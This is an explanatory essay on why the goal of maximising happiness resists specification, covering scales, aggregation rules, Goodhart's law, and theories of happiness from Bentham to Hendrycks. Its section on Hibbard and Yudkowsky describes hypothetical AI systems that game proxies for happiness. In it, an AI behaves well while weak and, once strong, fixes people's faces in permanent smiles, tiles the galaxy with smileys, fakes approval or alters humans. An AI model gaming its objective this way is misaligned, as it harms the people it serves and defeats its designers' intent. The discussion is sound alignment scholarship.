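# Maximising happiness: why vague goals are hard to specify and why proxies for them fail

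## What the instruction to maximise happiness leaves undecided

To maximise happiness is to choose the available course of action that produces the most happiness. Jeremy Bentham and later utilitarians used roughly this test to judge whether an action was right. Governments and economists now survey people about how satisfied they are with their lives, partly to judge policies by the answers. In AI safety research, the phrase has become a stock example of a vague goal that sounds clear.

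In the instruction to maximise happiness, "maximise" is easier to define than "happiness". Maximising requires a set of options, a ranking of them from worse to better, and a top element, which is an option that no other option beats. The ranking must cover every pair of options and must not run in a circle, so if A beats B and B beats C, then C cannot beat A. These two conditions guarantee a top element on a finite list, but an endless list may have no top element, just as there is no largest whole number. A ranking is usually written as an objective function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Given such a rule, maximising is a search that a computer can carry out.

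The instruction to maximise happiness does not include a rule for expressing happiness in numbers. Anyone who wants such a rule has to decide what happiness is, what scale to measure it on, how to combine different people's scores, and which measurable quantity will stand in for it in practice.

Some people hold that happiness is pleasure, so a life is happy to the extent that it feels good from moment to moment. Others hold that it is satisfaction with life, meaning a person's own judgement of how their life is going as a whole. Still others hold that what matters is fulfilled desire, so people do well when the world is as they want it to be, even if they never find out. A life can go well by one of these standards and badly by another. The parent of a newborn may feel miserable for most of a week and still report being deeply satisfied with life. A man whose wife is having an affair he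 doesn't know about may have both pleasure and satisfaction, but not the faithful marriage he wants.

### Scales, and an example with four people

Even if everyone agrees that happiness means satisfaction with life, it still has to be expressed in numbers, and how much information they give depends on the scale. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, diamond (10) is harder than corundum (9), which is harder than topaz (8), but the step from 9 to 10 is far larger than the step from 8 to 9. On a cardinal scale, the differences between numbers have meaning too. For example, the difference in temperature between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius is the same as the difference between 20 and 30.

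Averages make sense only on a cardinal scale, because they depend on the gaps between values. A monotone transformation relabels values in a way that keeps their order but may change those gaps, such as turning 1, 2, 3 into 1, 2, 50. This loses no information on an ordinal scale, but the average of the lowest and highest labels rises from 2, equal to the middle label, to 25.5, far above it. Averaging scores from several people also requires one person's 6 to stand for the same amount as another's.

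Now suppose there are four people and two plans. Each person has a life satisfaction score, which is their answer, usually from 0 to 10, to a survey question about their life as a whole. Under plan P, all four would score 6. Under plan Q, three would score 9 and the fourth would score 1.

| Plan | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
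| Q | 9, 9, 9, 1 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 12 |

The mean is the total divided by the number of people, which is 24/4 = 6 for P and 28/4 = 7 for Q. The median is the middle score when the scores are in order or, with four people, the midpoint of the two middle scores. The variance measures how unequal the scores are. It is the average of the squared distances of the scores from the mean. For Q the distances are 2, 2, 2 and −6, and their squares add up to 48, so the variance is 48/4 = 12.

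Q is the better plan by the mean and the median, and P is better by the minimum. Two officials could agree on every number in the table and still recommend different plans, because they hold different aggregation rules, which are rules that turn many people's scores into one ranking of outcomes. "Maximise happiness" does not specify which rule to use. Someone who thinks the fourth person's 1 should count for more than the others' comfort has not misunderstood the instruction, even though its wording may seem to favour the mean or the total. The mean and the total give the same verdict as long as the number of people stays the same.

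Using the mean also requires a cardinal scale, whereas using the median or the minimum in this example requires only the order of the scores, provided that different people's scores are comparable at all.

### Measures that fail as targets

The instruction also leaves undecided what to measure. Nobody can measure happiness directly, so anyone who pursues it in practice pursues a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. Survey answers, smiles, purchases and approving clicks are all proxies for happiness. The worry that proxies become worse measures once people rely on them is older than its application to AI, and it arose in two fields at about the same time.

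Donald T. Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, wrote from 1969 onwards about how indicators fail when they are used to make decisions. His best-known paper on this, *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976, reprinted 2011), a version of which he presented in 1974, proposes two "pessimistic laws": the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the activity it tracks. One example was the police clearance rate, the share of crimes that a department solves. Burglars caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, which improved the rate. The sociologist whose fieldwork Campbell drew on believed that many of those confessions were false. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended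 on pupils' gains in a test taught pupils the answers to some of its questions. Soviet nail factories made the largest nails when their target was set by weight, and the smallest when it was set by number.

Campbell also discussed opinion surveys, the closest thing in his paper to a happiness score. He expected that once respondents knew what a survey would decide, political campaigns would steer their answers and something like ballot-box stuffing would occur. His "laws" are best read as tendencies, because he acknowledged that his evidence was mostly anecdotal and thought that some indicators, such as the American census and the cost-of-living index, had stayed fairly free of distortion.

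Charles Goodhart, a British economist at the Bank of England, came to the idea from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each chose the measure of money that had so far tracked nominal incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the measures the banks had chosen seemed to be the worst affected. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a pattern in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once the authorities try to use it for control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018 repost), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, he calls this a throwaway line based on limited observation. He grants that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 would have weakened the relationships anyway.

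The effect Goodhart noticed can occur without anyone cheating. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives an example. Sales of wedding rings predict weddings, and weddings predict births a year or so later, so a government might try to slow population growth by restricting the sale of rings. Couples would then marry without rings, or have children without marrying. The correlation was real, but it depended on customs that the policy would give people a reason to drop.

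Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, holds that Campbell noted the problem first and that Goodhart noted it later, independently. The wording most people now quote came later still, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the audit of British universities and took the idea from the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version drops Goodhart's "tend to" and so sounds like a theorem, which neither Goodhart nor Campbell had offered.

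*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) extends the idea to any system that optimises a metric. It treats the failure as a matter of degree, in which optimising a metric can improve the system until further optimisation does no good or does harm. How far the failure goes depends on the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard and how widely a system searches for higher-scoring outcomes. A police department tries only a few ways of gaming its figures. The debate about AI began with the question of what would happen if the search were vastly better.

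### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted an alternative to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Hibbard (2001) argued in *Super-intelligent Machines* that laws are ambiguous, and he disliked the prospect of a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. He proposed that simple machines first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into far more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever behaviour had led to it. Later accounts have tended to mention only smiles. Arbital's *Happiness maximizer*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, lists the case among the field's central examples but mentions only pictures of smiling faces.

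Hibbard recognised the aggregation problem from the start and warned against reducing the machines' values to a single number such as average happiness, since that might reward behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. In Plan Q, if the fourth person dies, the mean for the remaining three is 9, up from 7. By 2006 he wanted the machine to keep counting the dead, at the most unhappy value on the scale. With the fourth person counted at 0, the mean is 27/4, or 6.75, so the death lowers it.

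Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the proxy was the problem. In a May 2003 email exchange, preserved in Hibbard's reply (2003), he objected that a euphoric drug would satisfy the proposal, and so would quintillions of "tiny little micromachined mannequins". Hibbard answered that an intelligent mind would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with family, health, freedom and meaningful work, and would act on it.

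In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that replaced the mannequins with microscopic pictures of smiley faces tiling the galaxy. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario self-contradictory because the machine would be clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one.

This retort fails because telling two things apart is a different task from classifying them as someone else would wish, as Yudkowsky wrote in an email of 12 June 2006. Any competent system can tell a smiley from a face, but the images alone don't determine whether both count as "smiles". Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) supports this by counting the possible ways to classify images. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power 65,536 possible images. Call that number N. A rule that sorts images into smiles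 and non-smiles can place each of the N images in either group, so there are 2 to the power N possible rules. Each new labelled example eliminates half of the remaining rules, so a thousand examples leave 2 to the power (N − 1,000). Some of these rules agree with the programmers about every photograph in the training set but disagree with them about molecular smileys, which no one thought to include.

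The count alone cannot show that a system will learn the wrong rule, because the same argument would imply that no system could learn to recognise faces in new photographs, and systems do. The result depends on which of the surviving rules a given learning method favours (Yudkowsky's term is its inductive bias), which the count does not measure. Hibbard was hopeful about this. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he points out that people learn what others value by living close to them for a long time, and thinks it reasonable to expect as much of more intelligent machines. Even if he is right, a machine can predict very well what its makers meant by "smile" and still pursue whatever the hard-wired recogniser accepts, if the recogniser is what rewards it.

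Yudkowsky argues that the plan would fail even with a perfect recogniser. While the system is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it passes every test. Once it is strong, it can fix people's faces in a permanent smile and make copies. In an email of 5 June 2006, Hibbard cited a revised design from 2004 in which the machine keeps relearning what happiness looks like and is rewarded when people agree that it is right. This replaced smiles with another proxy, people's agreement, and Yudkowsky replied that the machine could build tiny speakers that chirp their agreement.

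Hibbard never accepted the smiley argument, but he did give up the proposal. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) concedes that the machine would modify human beings to make them easier to satisfy. This objection is arguably more troubling than the smiley argument, because it applies even if the machine correctly recognises people and their satisfaction. If the result is still unwelcome, then satisfaction is not quite what was meant by happiness, and the definition is at fault as well as the proxy.

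Most disputes about maximising happiness concern one or two of the four choices. Philosophers who treat happiness as a quantity disagree with those who deny that it has a single scale about what happiness is and how far numbers can represent it. The dispute over whether economists may average survey scores is about the scale, and the dispute over how much a high average excuses a wide spread in happiness is about the aggregation rule. Other disputes are about the proxy. Some people claim that every written measure fails when a system maximises it, and others reply that a system can safely pursue an imperfect goal within limits. The record of institutions and companies that optimised measures of satisfaction also concerns the choice of proxy.

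## The case that happiness is a quantity to be maximised

Some philosophers and economists think the instruction to maximise happiness is much less vague than it looks. They hold that happiness is pleasure minus pain, that each moment of a person's life contains a definite amount of it, and that these amounts add up over time and across people. On this view, the total has a definite value even if nobody can measure it.

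### Bentham's list and Edgeworth's unit

Jeremy Bentham explained how to work out such a total in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). For one person, he wrote, the value of a pleasure depends on its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it will come. An act that causes pleasure also has "fecundity", the chance that more pleasure will follow, and "purity", the chance that pain won't follow. When an act affects several people, Bentham also counts its "extent", the number of people affected. His method is to add up the pleasures the act would bring one person, subtract the pains, do the same for everyone else affected and sum the balances. He didn't expect anyone to do this before every decision, but he thought a judgement became more exact the closer it came to the full procedure.

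Bentham argued that people already reason this way about property. Buyers value land more if they can keep it longer, are surer of getting it and can have it sooner. He conceded that they ignore how intense the pleasure from it will be, because that depends on what each owner will do with the land. This gap is awkward because years and people are easy to count, but intensity has no obvious unit. Bentham didn't supply one or say how much extra duration makes up for a loss of intensity.

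In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth proposed measuring pleasure in units of the smallest increment that a person can notice. He was applying an idea from Gustav Fechner and other experimental psychologists, who had been measuring sensations this way. Edgeworth's rule was that "just-perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable". *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) describes this as an attempt to make utilitarianism an exact science based on psychophysics and evolutionary biology.

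With this unit, Edgeworth could define the greatest happiness as the greatest possible value of a triple integral, ∫∫∫ dn dt dp, where dp is a just-perceivable increment of pleasure, dt an instant of time and dn an individual. For one person, the integral is the area under a curve of pleasure against time. Suppose Ann spends an hour at a concert and her pleasure climbs steadily from 0 to 6 increments above neutral. The curve is a triangle with an area of ½ × 1 × 6 = 3 increment-hours. She then walks home for half an hour at a steady 2, which adds 1, and has toothache for an hour at 3 below neutral, which subtracts 3. Her total is 1. If Ben has the same evening without the toothache, his total is 4, and their combined total is 5. The integral also fixes how intensity trades off against duration and the number of people. A pleasure of 6 increments is worth as much as a pleasure of 2 that lasts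 three times as long or is shared by three times as many people.

Edgeworth called his principles practical and self-evident, and did not claim to have proved them. He later argued that if someone preferred one just-perceivable increment of pleasure to another, the preferred one must contain more pleasure and so consist of at least two increments. But this assumes that any difference in pleasure is large enough to notice, which is close to what he needed to show. Comparing people is also difficult. A trained wine taster can notice many more steps between a poor wine and an excellent one than a beginner can, but it isn't obvious that she therefore enjoys the excellent one more.

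The theory also implies how wealth should be divided. Edgeworth assumed that each extra amount of wealth brings less pleasure than the one before. If two people have the same capacity for pleasure, an equal split is best, because moving money from the richer to the poorer adds more pleasure than it takes away. If their capacities differ, the person who gets more pleasure from wealth should have more of it. Suppose Ann gets 2√m units of pleasure from an amount of wealth m, while Ben gets √m. Splitting 100 equally gives them 14.1 and 7.1 units, a total of 21.2. The best split gives Ann 80 and Ben 20, which brings them 17.9 and 4.5 units, a total of 22.4. Edgeworth believed that capacity for pleasure rose with "evolution", and concluded that in any general improvement of the population the most advanced should advance most. He had little evidence for ranking people this way. He allowed that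 in a famine even people of unequal capacity should receive equal shares, since no amount of refined pleasure makes up for extreme privation.

### Ng's argument that feelings come in amounts

From the 1930s most economists gave up on measuring pleasure. They followed Lionel Robbins, who thought no one could see into another person's mind, and used the word "utility" only to record which of two options someone prefers. In *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability*, Yew-Kwang Ng (1997) defended the older view with an example. It compares your present situation (A), the same situation plus an ant bite (B), and being thrown into a pool of sulphuric acid (C). Anyone would prefer A to B and B to C. If preferences were purely ordinal, nobody could say that the gap between A and B is smaller than the gap between B and C, and Ng finds it incredible that anyone could believe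 this.

The example shows that people can rank gaps between outcomes as well as the outcomes themselves. This is more than an ordinal scale allows, but it doesn't yet assign a number to each feeling. For that, a person would have to consistently rank the gaps between many finely graded feelings. One could then find the feeling halfway between two others, and keep halving the gaps until only the zero and the size of the unit were left to choose. Ng thinks the zero isn't arbitrary either, because there is a natural neutral point where a person neither enjoys nor suffers. Happiness would then be measurable in the way weight is, so "twice as much" would have a meaning, which it doesn't for temperature in Celsius.

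People often can't tell which of two gaps in happiness is larger. Ng replies that he may also be unable to tell which of two differently shaped containers holds more water, but volume is still a quantity. He thinks comparisons between people face only the same practical difficulty. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2024), Ng claims that your preference for avoiding a pool of boiling water is at least a hundred times as strong as his own preference for avoiding an ant bite. It is hard to disagree, though most policies involve much closer comparisons. To make these possible, Ng developed a questionnaire in *Happiness surveys* (1996) that asks about happiness in just-perceivable increments.

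Ordinary surveys don't do this. In *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, Plant (2024) points out that Ng's arguments are about feelings and don't establish that survey scores are cardinal. Feelings could come in exact amounts even if people used a 0–10 scale in very different ways. Whether people do use it so differently is an empirical question.

### Kahneman's reconstruction

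If feelings come in amounts, we could in principle record them as they happen. In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin revived Bentham's idea under the name "experienced utility" and distinguished it from the "decision utility" that economists infer from choices. They imagine a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters, and his choices don't show which one is better for him.

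People with normal memories make related mistakes. In one trial of an experiment, 32 people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Twenty-one of them recorded a clear drop in pain during the extra half-minute, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4 on a scale up to 14. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 17 of these 21 chose the longer one.

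A rough calculation shows how far remembered pain can differ from total pain. If the pain stayed at 8.5 for the first minute and then fell evenly to 4.4 over the long trial's extra 30 seconds, the short trial contains 8.5 × 60 = 510 point-seconds of pain. The long trial adds 30 seconds at an average of 6.45, for a total of 703.5. But Kahneman and colleagues report that people judge an episode roughly by the average of its worst moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. By that rule the short trial scores 8.5 and the long one 6.45. Doctors used this effect in a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, leaving the instrument in place for about an extra minute for half of them. These patients rated the whole procedure as less bad, so maximising patients' later ratings would mean adding discomfort.

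For the total itself, Kahneman and colleagues state three axioms:

- Adding a stretch of neutral experience to an episode leaves its total unchanged.
- Improving the feeling at some moment never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole, whatever comes before or after.

They prove that these axioms hold if and only if some value function v, with v(0) = 0, ranks episodes by the integral ∫ v(u(t)) dt, where u(t) is the person's rating at time t and v never falls as the rating rises. The ratings need only be in the right order and have a true neutral point, because v turns them into amounts. If two minutes at level 3 are as good as one minute at level 5, then v(5) is twice v(3). Someone still has to make such judgements about whole episodes, because the ratings alone don't determine v. With a further axiom, which makes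 equal steps in the ratings count equally, v is no longer needed and the total is the area under the curve of u(t).

The order of moments makes no difference to this total, so a life that starts badly and ends well scores the same as one with the same moments in reverse. How soon a moment comes doesn't matter either, although Bentham included nearness in time in his list. The ratings must also include everything that matters about a moment. A strenuous afternoon walk feels different to someone who spent the morning playing tennis, so the theory can treat the two periods separately only if the afternoon's ratings reflect the tiredness. Finally, a rating must mean the same thing throughout. Kahneman and colleagues accept that this condition is likely to fail for comparisons between a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult.

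*Back to Kahneman* (2024) argues that few slices of life may meet such conditions, because the measurement must capture every relevant aspect of the experience and the slice must be independent of whatever else it is combined with. A safari that someone enjoys remembering for decades is hard to treat as a separate fortnight. *Objective happiness* (Kahneman, 1999) defines happiness over a period as the average of momentary utility, but concedes that a purely hedonic notion of that utility is inadequate. The 1997 paper also claims less than Bentham did. It applies only where a separate value judgement has already made experience the right criterion, and it states that this doesn't cover all human outcomes.

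### Why add people up

Everything so far could be true of each person separately. Edgeworth moved from one person to many by assuming that an increment of happiness counts the same whoever feels it. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published an argument that starts instead from choices under risk.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that if a person's choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways, one can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the numbers, weighted by their probabilities. Harsanyi's first premise is that each individual's preferences are consistent in this way. He then assumes the same of the social ranking, the one that a moral judge would use to compare outcomes for everyone. His last premise is that if every individual is indifferent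 between two prospects, the social ranking is indifferent too. The conclusion is that the social ranking must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

where uᵢ is the utility of person i and aᵢ is that person's weight. If the social ranking must also favour any option that someone prefers and nobody opposes, all the weights are positive. Making them equal takes the further assumptions that utilities are comparable between people and that everyone counts alike.

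A coin toss shows why utilities are summed. Suppose heads gives Ann a utility of 10 and Ben 0, and tails gives Ann 0 and Ben 10. Each has an expected utility of 5, so each is indifferent between the toss and a certain 5 for both. The social ranking must then place the two options equally. Because the social value of a gamble is also its expected value, the social value of (5, 5) must be exactly halfway between those of (10, 0) and (0, 10), which rules out a bonus for equality.

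Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that these utilities need not measure happiness, and John Weymark developed the objection in 1991. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities represent choices between gambles. Suppose Ann and Ben are both cautious about gambling with happiness itself, so the utility that represents each person's choices is the square root of that person's happiness. An outcome in which each has 25 units of happiness scores √25 + √25 = 10. An outcome in which Ann has 100 and Ben has none also scores √100 + √0 = 10. Harsanyi's theorem is still valid, but his sum ranks the two outcomes as equally good even though the second contains twice as much happiness as the first.

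Ng replied in a 1997 paper, claiming to have proved that von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility does measure subjective satisfaction. His argument uses axioms no stronger than theirs and the fact that people cannot notice very small differences. On his account, people avoid risks with their income because extra income brings them less and less happiness, and they have no further reason to avoid risks with happiness itself. The dispute therefore depends on whether a reasonable person could choose a guaranteed 30 units of happiness over an even chance of 100 or nothing. That choice doesn't look confused. If it is reasonable, Sen and Weymark are right, and Harsanyi's theorem alone can't justify maximising total happiness.

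Harsanyi himself wanted to count people's informed preferences. Ng replies in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (1999) that this counts some people more than once. If Ann wants Ben to be happy for his own sake, satisfying both their preferences counts Ben's happiness twice. Ng would count any pleasure Ann takes in Ben's happiness, but not her concern for him.

Ng also argues for adding up people's happiness without using gambles. He starts from what he calls the weak majority preference criterion, which says that in a population with an even number of people, x is better for society than y if at least half prefer x and nobody prefers y. Since people have no preference between options they can't tell apart, a noticeable gain for half the population outweighs an unnoticeable loss for the other half. Likewise, a noticeable loss for half outweighs an unnoticeable gain for the rest.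 If social welfare changes smoothly, it must therefore stay the same when half the population gains and the other half loses, each by an amount just too small to notice.

Suppose Ann and Ben each go up by this small amount while Cara and Dev each go down by it. Then Ann and Cara go up, and Ben and Dev go down. Ben and Cara are back where they started, Ann is two steps up, Dev is two steps down, and social welfare hasn't changed. The same reasoning applies to any pair, however well off either is, so only the total matters. But the criterion already contains much of this conclusion. Someone who thinks the worst off have a stronger claim would deny that an unnoticeable loss to a miserable person always matters less than a noticeable gain to a contented one.

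### Wellbeing-years in policy appraisal

Governments can't record everyone's feelings from moment to moment, so those that use the approach rely on surveys. Their unit is the wellbeing-year, or WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction on a 0–10 scale for one person for one year. The British Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), a supplement to its manual for judging public spending, values a wellbeing-year at £13,000 in 2019 prices, within a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The lower figure comes from health policy, where the Treasury values a year of life in full health at about £70,000. It takes that year to be worth about seven points of life satisfaction, which makes each point worth about £10,000.

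An official could use the central figure to choose between the two plans for four people described earlier. If the scores last for a year, plan P (6, 6, 6, 6) yields 24 wellbeing-years and plan Q (9, 9, 9, 1) yields 28. Q is worth 4 × £13,000 = £52,000 more, and the official should choose it unless it costs at least that much more than P. The fourth person's score of 1 affects the choice only by lowering Q's total.

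The sum multiplies people, time and degree, as Edgeworth's does, but it uses life satisfaction scores, which are not integrals of feelings. Kahneman's experiments give some reason to doubt that people's overall judgements follow such integrals. The method also relies on the scores being cardinal and comparable between people.

### A wellbeing function for AI

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applies the idea to machines in *Happiness*, a section of his textbook. An AI system that aimed to make people happier could use a general-purpose wellbeing function, which scores each available action by its effect on human wellbeing. Researchers have built limited versions. They trained one model on written scenarios that people had rated for pleasantness, so that it could score new ones. It gave −6 to touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a plugged-in charger, a challenge that Amazon's Alexa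 had once suggested to a ten-year-old girl.

The model also scored a trolley problem, in which a train is heading for three people and a lever would divert it towards one. Pulling the lever scored −4.6 and leaving it alone scored −7.9. A utilitarian would rank the two options the same way but would expect a larger gap. If zero is neutral and the harms add up, hitting three people should be about three times as bad as hitting one, but here it is only 1.7 times as bad. The model appears to have learned how unpleasant a scenario sounds, which makes it a proxy for the total that Bentham and Edgeworth had in mind.

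Hendrycks suggests using such a function as an "artificial conscience" for a system that has some other goal. The system scores each action by its expected reward, minus a penalty if the action's predicted wellbeing falls below a threshold. With a threshold of −5, the charger challenge would incur the penalty, but pulling the lever would not.

He acknowledges that going further is difficult. Whoever builds the function has to decide how to weigh the short-term pain of study or exercise against later happiness, how much the happiness of future people counts, and how much risk to take with it. The task is also enormous. If a moment lasts about three seconds, a seventy-year life has around half a billion waking moments, and there are billions of people. *Happiness* also discusses digital minds, which might one day feel more intense pleasure than humans can and need fewer resources to stay alive.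 Under Edgeworth's rule, such beings would have a claim to most of the world's resources.

The hardest case for the view is wireheading, producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain. A powerful AI whose only task was to increase happiness might do this to everyone, and Hendrycks notes that most people dislike the idea. Ng, however, calls for research into stimulating the brain's pleasure centres and favours widespread use of the technique, with safeguards, because the pleasure doesn't wear off as ordinary pleasures do. Hendrycks considers the possibility that friendship, knowledge, achievement and autonomy are good for people whether or not they enjoy them. If so, a function that counts only pleasure leaves out part of what makes a life go well.

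## The case that happiness has no single scale

If friendship and knowledge are good for people whether or not they enjoy them, a wellbeing function needs a rate of exchange between them and pleasure. Some philosophers doubt that such rates exist, and some economists doubt that anyone can put two people's happiness on the same scale. If either group is right, some pairs of outcomes have no ranking. An objective function can't leave a pair unranked, because it assigns each outcome a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

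### Robbins on comparing minds

In the early 1930s most English economists still argued, much as Edgeworth had, that moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction because people value an extra pound less the more they have. Robbins (1932), in *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, objected that this draws a conclusion about two people from a premise about one. A man's choices may show that his tenth loaf matters less to him than his first, but not that a rich man's last pound matters less to him than a poor man's does to the poor man.

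Robbins argued that we can find out whether A prefers one thing to another by asking A or watching what A chooses. But if we ask A and B whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, they may only give conflicting answers. Robbins granted that people compare satisfactions every day, but thought they were following conventions, such as the assumption Western democracies make for some purposes that people in similar circumstances are capable of equal satisfaction. If a visitor from another civilisation claimed that his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as a lower caste, Robbins thought we could call the claim hateful but couldn't refute it. He allowed that convenience or ultimate values might justify redistribution, but denied that science could justify it.

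The Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons raised this doubt before Robbins. In a passage quoted in *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016), he wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, and that nobody could discover the difference if it were in the same ratio in all directions. He was right that choices wouldn't reveal it. Suppose Ben gets 3 units of pleasure from a concert and 2 from a walk. If the true figures were 3,000 and 2,000, he would still prefer the concert and accept the same gambles. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how to scale Ben's utility against other people's, because giving everyone equal weight presupposes that their utilities are comparable.

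But besides choices, facial expressions, reports and the state of the nervous system are also evidence of how strongly someone feels. Robbins dismissed a blood test as "a test of blood, not satisfaction", but nobody observes other people's preferences directly either, and he was content to infer those from what people say and do. Taken strictly, his argument would also imply that nobody can know that anyone else feels anything at all.

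Another reply is that rough comparisons can be enough. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) argues that people who give different weights to equity and liberty can still agree on many rankings, and that these are enough for many decisions. The same approach works for comparing people. In the earlier example, moving from plan P (6, 6, 6, 6) to plan Q (9, 9, 9, 1) gives three people 3 points each and takes 5 from the fourth. Suppose each of the fourth person's points is worth w of the others' points. Q then has the higher total if 5w is less than 9, which means w must be below 1.8. Someone who is sure only that w lies between ⅔ and 1½ can still conclude that Q has the higher total, but someone who thinks w could be anything from a tenth to ten cannot.

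Robbins's argument therefore rules out such comparisons only if we know very little about w. How much we know is partly an empirical question, though Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang have shown that relabelling a survey scale can reverse comparisons of average happiness.

### Pleasures that outrank any amount of others

Even one person's happiness might lack a single scale if pleasures differ in kind. John Stuart Mill held that some pleasures are of higher quality than others, and that people who have experienced both should judge which are higher. On one reading of Mill, even the smallest amount of a higher pleasure outranks any amount of a lower one. The philosopher James Griffin calls this "trumping", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*.

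Economists call the resulting order lexical, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary. Let (h, l) stand for a life with h units of higher pleasure and l units of lower pleasure. The order ranks lives by h, and uses l only to break ties. So (2, 0) ranks above (1, 1,000,000), and (2, 5) ranks above (2, 4). This ranking covers every pair of lives and has no cycles. Yet Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no objective function can represent it if h and l can take any real value.

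An obvious attempt is to give higher pleasure an enormous weight, for example u = 1,000,000h + l. But then a gain of one ten-millionth of a unit of higher pleasure adds only 0.1 to u, so a single unit of lower pleasure outweighs it. A larger weight fails in the same way for a smaller gain. The general proof, which Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, gives in a set of lecture slides, rules out every other formula too:

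1. Suppose that some function u represents the order. For each real number a, compare the lives (a, 1) and (a, 2). The second is better, so u(a, 2) is greater than u(a, 1), and there is an interval between the two values.
2. If b is greater than a, then (b, 1) is better than (a, 2). The interval for b therefore lies wholly above the interval for a, and no two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval on the number line contains a rational number, meaning a fraction of two whole numbers. Since the intervals don't overlap, each contains a different one.
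4. There would then be a different rational number for every real number. This is impossible, because an endless list can include all the rational numbers but can't include all the real numbers.

The result rules out a single number but not maximising. *The Foundations of Utility* (Chipman, 1960) represents orderings of this kind by a list of real numbers, called a vector. A system could maximise the first number in the list and use the second to break ties. The proof also depends on amounts that vary continuously. Dean shows that a single number per outcome is always enough when the outcomes can be counted off one by one. Each new outcome gets a number between those of the outcomes just worse and just better, and there is always another number between any two. A computer distinguishes only finitely many outcomes, so one number per outcome could be enough for it.

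The difficulty returns when outcomes are uncertain. If any increase in the chance of a higher pleasure outranks any amount of lower pleasure, no finite weight on the higher pleasure is large enough, because the increase can be as small as you like. This also makes the strict reading of Mill hard to believe. Almost everything we do slightly changes the chance that someone will read a great poem, so the pleasures of food and warmth would almost never affect which action is best.

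On a milder reading of Mill, a substantial amount of higher pleasure outranks any amount of lower pleasure, though a tiny amount may not. A single number can represent this ranking, such as u = h + l/(1 + l), where h is the amount of higher pleasure and l is the amount of lower pleasure. The second term is always less than 1, so one unit of higher pleasure, which scores 1, outranks any amount of lower pleasure alone. Even 999 units of lower pleasure score 0.999. Someone who believes in a single scale can therefore accept much of what is attractive in Mill's view.

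### A quiet life and an adventurous one

Two goods are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. Suppose Cara could spend her life in the village where she grew up, with a garden and old friends, or sail around the world. She has thought hard about both lives and judges neither to be better. If they were equally good, a slight improvement to the village life, such as adding a greenhouse, would make it better than sailing. But Cara doesn't find the village life with a greenhouse better than sailing. So the original lives weren't equally good, and since neither was better, they are incommensurable.

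The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, discusses it with careers in accounting and skydiving, and concludes that there is a fourth way for two things to compare, which she calls being "on a par". To show that such lives are still comparable, she imagines making the adventurous life worse in tiny steps until it is plainly worse than the quiet one. The two lives are then comparable, and no tiny step could turn comparable lives into incomparable ones, so the original pair must be comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable", much as one can "prove" that a single grain is a heap by removing grains from a heap one at a time. This dispute hardly matters to someone writing an objective function, because numbers can't express parity any better than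 incomparability.

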